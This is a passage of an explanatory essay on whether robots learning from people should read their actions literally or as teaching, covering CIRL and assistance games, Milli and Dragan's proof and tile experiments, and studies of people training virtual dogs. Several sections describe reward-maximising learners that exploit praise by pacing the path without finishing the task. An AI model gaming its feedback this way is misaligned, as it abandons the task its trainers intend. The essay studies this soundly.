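Most of the benefit came from the person's teaching. When the person taught, a literal robot that expected no errors did as well as either pragmatic robot. A pragmatic robot had a clear advantage only over a literal robot that expected errors, perhaps because the literal robot gave informative choices less weight in case they were mistakes.

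Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot with 12 real people, who each cooked with both kinds of robot on a screen. The pragmatic robot was only marginally more successful overall (p = 0.08) and was clearly better only in the hardest version, which had five recipes. Ten of the 12 people preferred it, but the researchers had told them which robot was designed to treat their actions as teaching, and ten of the 12 had a technical background. Many said they had behaved similarly with both robots, including one who tried to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible with either. If people teach regardless of the robot's design, a robot could benefit from treating their actions as teaching, but 12 people are too few to establish that.

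### Assistance games since then

Researchers now often call CIRL and related games "assistance games". *Pragmatic Reasoning in Design* (2026) still cites *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, CIRL and the work of Fisac and colleagues. The main advance has been in scale. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help someone build a house in a version of Minecraft when the assistant doesn't know what the house should look like. The game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, while earlier assistance games had fewer than 20.

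The assistant uses a neural network to predict the person's goal and next action, then uses those predictions to search through possible moves. It trains with a simulated person, which Laidlaw and colleagues built from recordings of real players rather than from a theory of teaching. They recorded five people building houses over 18 sessions, half of them with a human helper, trained a model to imitate their actions, and combined it with planning. Two simulated people that only pursued reward, one of them close to the noisy-choice rule, predicted real players' actions much less accurately and built houses unrealistically fast. An assistant trained with the imitation-based simulation can learn whatever teaching habits appear in the recordings, so its designers don't have to assume that people teach in a particular way.

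In simulation, the assistant built about 26 percent of the house and saved the person around 65 actions out of 245. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. They were particularly impressed by how it learned from corrections. When a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, it broke others that were wrong in the same way. Laidlaw and colleagues propose training chat assistants similarly, with one language model playing the user and another judging whether the task is complete, but they did not test this.

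## Is it safer for a machine to take people literally?

A pragmatic robot does well with a person who is teaching, but it often can't tell whether she is. It could mistake a lesson for ordinary behaviour, or ordinary behaviour for a lesson. Milli and Dragan compared the two mistakes and proved that a literal robot watching a teacher always does at least as well as a pragmatic robot watching someone who is just doing the task.

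### Four pairs and three inequalities

The proof covers any game in which the person and the robot share one payoff, which includes CIRL. The payoff can be the reward that the robot goes on to earn, or the accuracy of what it infers. Write H₀ for a literal person, H₁ for a teacher, R₀ for a literal robot, R₁ for a pragmatic robot and U for the payoff that a pair receives. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

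Each inequality takes one line to prove:

- The pragmatic robot is by definition the best response to a teacher, so a literal robot can't do better with her.
- The teacher adapts her behaviour to a literal robot, so the pair does at least as well as it would if she ignored the robot.
- The literal robot is the best response to a literal person, so a pragmatic robot can't do better with her.

The proof requires the robot to respond perfectly to the kind of person it expects, but the person can be irrational in any way as long as her attempt to teach leaves the pair no worse off.

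Even that can fail. Suppose people who want X take a clear route 99 percent of the time and an ambiguous one 1 percent of the time. People who want Y take their own clear route 99 percent of the time and the same ambiguous one 1 percent of the time. A literal robot is certain of the goal after seeing a clear route, but gives each goal a 50 percent chance after seeing the ambiguous one. In their illustration, Milli and Dragan model the teacher using the showing rule with α = 1. She would then favour the clear route by only two to one, taking the ambiguous route a third of the time. A literal person takes it only 1 percent of the time, and so teaches the robot better. The teacher improves on the literal person only if α is above about 6.6.

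Milli and Dragan don't calculate payoffs for their grass example, but its numbers are enough to do so. Count "off limits" as 1 and "fine" as 0, and score the robot by the squared difference between the truth and the probability it gives to "off limits". A lower score is better. If the two possibilities are equally common, the average scores are:

| Person | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
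| Teaching | 1/18 | 0 |
| Just walking | 1/6 | 1/4 |

If the grass is off limits, a person who is just walking keeps to the pavement. The literal robot then puts the probability that the grass is off limits at 2/3, so its squared error is 1/9. If the grass is fine to walk on, she takes the pavement half the time, for an error of 4/9, and crosses the grass the other half, for an error of zero. The average error is 2/9 in that case and 1/6 across both cases.

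The pragmatic robot does worst because it becomes certain too easily. After seeing a person walk on the pavement once, it rules out that the grass is fine, and if she was just walking, it is wrong a third of the time. It is already certain, so it has no reason to ask her. If she crosses the grass the next day, Bayes' rule can't correct the mistake, because the robot has given the only possible explanation a probability of zero.

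Both robots guess "off limits" after the pavement and "fine" after the grass, so they tie if only their best guesses count. The literal robot's only advantage in this example is that it stays unsure when it should.

### What the ranking leaves open

A designer chooses the robot but not the person, so which robot to build depends on how many people teach, not only on which mismatch is worse. In the grass example, the literal robot reduces the average error by 1/12 if the person is just walking and increases it by 1/18 if she is teaching. It is therefore better on average if fewer than 60 percent of people teach. Other tasks would have a different break-even point, and the proof doesn't limit where it falls.

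The proof guarantees that the literal robot has a better worst case than the pragmatic robot. The literal robot's lowest payoff comes with a literal person, and a pragmatic robot would do no better with her. This is a good reason to choose the literal robot when nobody knows how many people will teach, or when one bad misreading matters more than average performance, but a weaker reason when users have just pressed a button marked "teach".

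The direction of an error may also matter more than its size. A robot that avoids a lawn it could have crossed does very little harm, but one that walks over new seed does some damage. Squared error and the accuracy score that Milli and Dragan used in their experiments both treat these mistakes alike.

### What happened with real paths

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on the Do and Show paths from the 2016 colour experiment. Each robot started with equal odds on the eight combinations of safe and dangerous colours, watched a path, and guessed the combination it then rated most probable. The robots used models of people from Ho and colleagues, who had chosen the parameter values in 2018 to make simulated paths look roughly like human ones.

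From most to least accurate, the pairs were:

1. literal robot, Show group
2. pragmatic robot, Show group
3. literal robot, Do group
4. pragmatic robot, Do group

The literal robot did better than the pragmatic robot in both groups, although in theory the pragmatic robot should do better when people are teaching. The literal robot's lead in the Show group was not significant, so the data don't establish that literal reading is better with teachers. But the pragmatic robot had no detectable advantage with teachers, the people it was designed for, even though its model of people had been tuned to the task.

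Milli and Dragan did find a significant difference between the literal robot with the Show group and the pragmatic robot with the Do group. The result agrees with the proof, but it's weaker evidence about the robots than it may seem, because the Show paths were more informative to begin with.

A pragmatic robot could misinterpret people in the Do group. If someone crosses one orange tile on her way to the goal and never needs to step on cyan, her path gives no information about whether cyan is safe. But a pragmatic robot is designed to expect a teacher to visit the safe colours, so it may treat the fact that she didn't step on cyan as a warning.

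The Show group is more puzzling. When Milli and Dragan replaced the real paths with paths simulated from the pedagogic model, the pragmatic robot did better than the literal one, as the theory predicts. So the problem must be that real teachers differ from simulated ones.

### Teachers who sometimes just do the task

Some people in the Show group may not have been teaching. Milli and Dragan checked which model described each person better. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7 percent of the Do group, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0 percent of the Show group. They then simulated a population in which 70 percent of people teach and the rest just do the task. The pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90 percent, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

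They also tried mixing the two models within each person, so that each move comes from the pedagogic model with some probability and from the literal model otherwise. An even mix fitted the Show group best, but adding only 1 percent of either model to the other was enough to improve the fit greatly. This is probably because a pure model can give an odd move a probability close to zero, which ruins the fit of the whole path, and a small share of the other model keeps that probability from falling so low.

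The pragmatic robot was still 97 percent accurate when all the simulated people followed the even mix. Its accuracy fell to 90 percent when each simulated person followed the mix that best fitted a real person. These individual mixes tended to cluster at two different levels, so people varied a lot, and this variation reduced accuracy more than the average amount of literal behaviour did.

This explains only part of the result. A pragmatic robot at 90 percent would still have beaten the literal robot, but with real people it didn't. Milli and Dragan conclude that people must also depart from the model in unidentified ways, and that the literal robot performs better under these departures. They consider this the more compelling reason to use the literal robot. Their inference from one dataset is reasonable, but the unidentified departures might be specific to this grid or these parameter values.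 In another task, they could just as well hurt the literal robot.

### A model can predict people better and read them worse

Milli and Dragan gave the pragmatic robot the mixed model of people, which predicted the Show group's moves much better, but the robot's accuracy did not improve. In their introduction, they describe fixing the robot by having it estimate how pedagogic each person is. The robot they tested assumed the same mix for everyone, so their result doesn't rule out that adapting to each person would help.

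They then proved that a better predictive model can even make inference worse. The proof is a small example with two goals, A and B, and three possible actions. The data contain nine observations:

| Goal | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 4 |

One model matches these frequencies exactly. It predicts that people with goal B choose action 2 a third of the time and action 3 two thirds of the time. A second model swaps those two probabilities and is otherwise the same. The observed actions are four times as probable under the first model as under the second.

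Now let a robot use each model to infer the goals, starting from even odds. Actions 1 and 3 give the goal away under both models, so only the three observations of action 2 matter. The accurate model leaves the robot at 50 percent each time, which gives the three true goals a joint probability of 1/8. The rival puts B at 2/3, and B was the goal in two of the three cases, so the joint probability is 1/3 × (2/3)² = 4/27, which is higher. (The paper prints the exponent as 3, which would make the rival worse and undo the proof. The correct exponent is 2.)

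The rival model scores higher because its error cancels the robot's mistaken assumption that both goals are equally common. B accounts for six of the nine observations. If the robot started with the correct odds of one to two, the accurate model would score higher, with 4/27 against the rival's 16/125. The example therefore proves that a model can be better at predicting what people do but worse at inferring their goals. It doesn't explain the tile result, where everyone did each of the eight combinations once and even odds were correct.

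Much of what people do, such as preferring straight lines or pausing at corners, has little to do with their goals. A model that captures these habits will predict behaviour well, but it may still infer goals poorly because it is wrong about the few moves that distinguish one goal from another. Milli and Dragan suggest fitting models directly for how well they recover goals, though they note that this calculation is harder because the score for each observation depends on every possible goal at once.

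### A learner that is unsure whether it is being taught

A robot can allow for both assumptions. In the grass example, suppose it considers the person equally likely to be teaching or just walking. When she takes the pavement, it puts the probability that the grass is off limits at 4/5, between the literal robot's 2/3 and the pragmatic robot's 1. Its average squared error is 0.02 with a teacher and 0.18 with someone who is just walking.

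The literal robot's errors are about 0.06 and 0.17, so the unsure robot does slightly worse with people who aren't teaching and clearly better with people who are. If half of all people teach, its average error is 0.10, against 0.11 for the literal robot and 0.125 for the pragmatic one. The unsure robot has to do best in that case because its assumption about the population is correct. It would lose some or all of this advantage if the real proportion were very different or if neither model described people well.

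The unsure observer that Ho and colleagues simulated in 2020 learned more from people who were teaching. By the end of a path in the colour task, its belief in the true combination was about 23 percentage points higher for the Show group than for the Do group. But this test compares two kinds of path, so it doesn't show whether the unsure observer would do better than a literal one on the same path. The researchers say they explored the idea only briefly.

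Human observers seem to offer another reply to Milli and Dragan, since they became slightly more accurate when told that their partner was teaching. Ho and colleagues describe this as consistent with the results from their simulated observers, which watched the same human paths. These results are hard to reconcile with Milli and Dragan's analysis, in which the literal robot did better. But Ho and colleagues scored each colour separately, while Milli and Dragan's robots had to get all three right. In their 2020 simulations, Ho and colleagues also assumed a 5 percent chance of a random move at every step, which makes the observer more forgiving.

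The human result also doesn't show that a robot would benefit. People who were told nothing about teaching may have suspected it anyway, so they weren't necessarily literal learners. People probably also have a better sense of how other people teach than any of these models does, so a pragmatic reading could help them and still be harmful in a machine with a cruder model.

### When taking people literally goes wrong

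Milli and Dragan suggest making robots easier to teach instead of better at detecting when someone is teaching them. They argue that simpler robots might be better if people find them easier to teach. Two of Austerweil's other studies are relevant to this suggestion, although the people in them taught with rewards and punishments instead of demonstrations.

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues asked people to train virtual dogs to follow a path to a house without entering the garden. A dog could treat a reward as something to collect, or as a sign that it had done the right thing. Suppose its owner praises every step towards the house. A dog that reads praise as a sign will learn the route, but one that wants as much praise as possible will do better by walking back and forth along the path and never going in.

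In the first experiment, each person saw 24 dogs make one move each and responded on a scale from a mild shock to a few treats. Of the 39 people analysed, 36 gave rewards that a dog could exploit by going in circles. With the top reward worth 1 point, a dog would have earned an average of 1.2 points by following most of the path and returning to the start through the garden. The researchers repeated the experiment with only physical rewards and punishments on the scale, and again with only praise and scolding. In these versions, 36 of 40 and 35 of 40 people gave rewards that a dog could exploit.

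Ho and colleagues tested whether people would correct the problem once they saw a dog exploit it. They ran three interactive experiments with 180 people each, in which the learner changed its behaviour in response to feedback over ten "days" of training. Some learners maximised reward, and others treated feedback as a sign of which actions were correct. People taught both kinds to stay on the path, but were much more successful at teaching the whole task to learners that treated feedback as a sign. The reward-maximisers often kept collecting praise without finishing the task.

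People didn't reduce the rewards that these learners were exploiting. The results were similar when the learner was a virtual child. A simulated teacher that rewarded reaching the house and punished wrong turns could train every type of learner, so the task was possible. Reward-maximisers that were better at maximising reward tended to be harder for people to train.

In this task the literal reading is the dangerous one, because a machine that took people's rewards at face value would conclude that they wanted a dog to pace up and down the path. This is consistent with Milli and Dragan's proof that the pragmatic robot does best when people really are communicating, as nearly everyone in this task was. To understand them, the learner needed only the simple rule that reward means right and punishment means wrong. The pragmatic robot in the tile task needed a detailed model of how a teacher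 plans a path, so it had many more ways to be wrong.

Chuang and colleagues' 2020 results seem to conflict with this. Their dogs started next to a door and had to learn to walk to it from any of four tiles in a row. People succeeded with 47 to 51 percent of the dogs that ignored future rewards but only 22 to 25 percent of those that gave them the most weight. That fits the earlier study, since a dog that ignores future rewards won't plan to go in circles. But people succeeded with only 26 to 33 percent of the dogs that were meant to read feedback as a sign.

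The conflict is probably smaller than it looks. One of the sign-reading dogs was mathematically the same as the easiest dog except in how fast it learned. Both treated feedback as a judgment of the move they had just made, but the sign-reading dog averaged all the feedback it had ever received for a move, while the easiest dog gave 90 percent of the weight to the latest feedback. In this task a teacher had to drive the dog away from the door before teaching it to come back, so old feedback interfered with new feedback, and people did better with the dog that adjusted quickly when their feedback changed.

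Everyone could see the dog's current preferences, and some people could also preview how each response would change them. The preview made no detectable difference to how often people succeeded (p = 0.42), though people who succeeded with it took slightly fewer steps on average. If that holds more widely, teachers may benefit less from previewing a complicated learner's reactions than from working with a learner whose reactions they can already predict.

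Taking people literally is similarly risky when a machine learns from their choices between a language model's outputs, because the noisy-choice rule treats even a systematic bias as random noise. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many choices, but if the bias is consistent, more choices will make a literal learner more confident in the wrong conclusion. Milli and Dragan's proof doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the literal robot has the right model of a person who isn't teaching.
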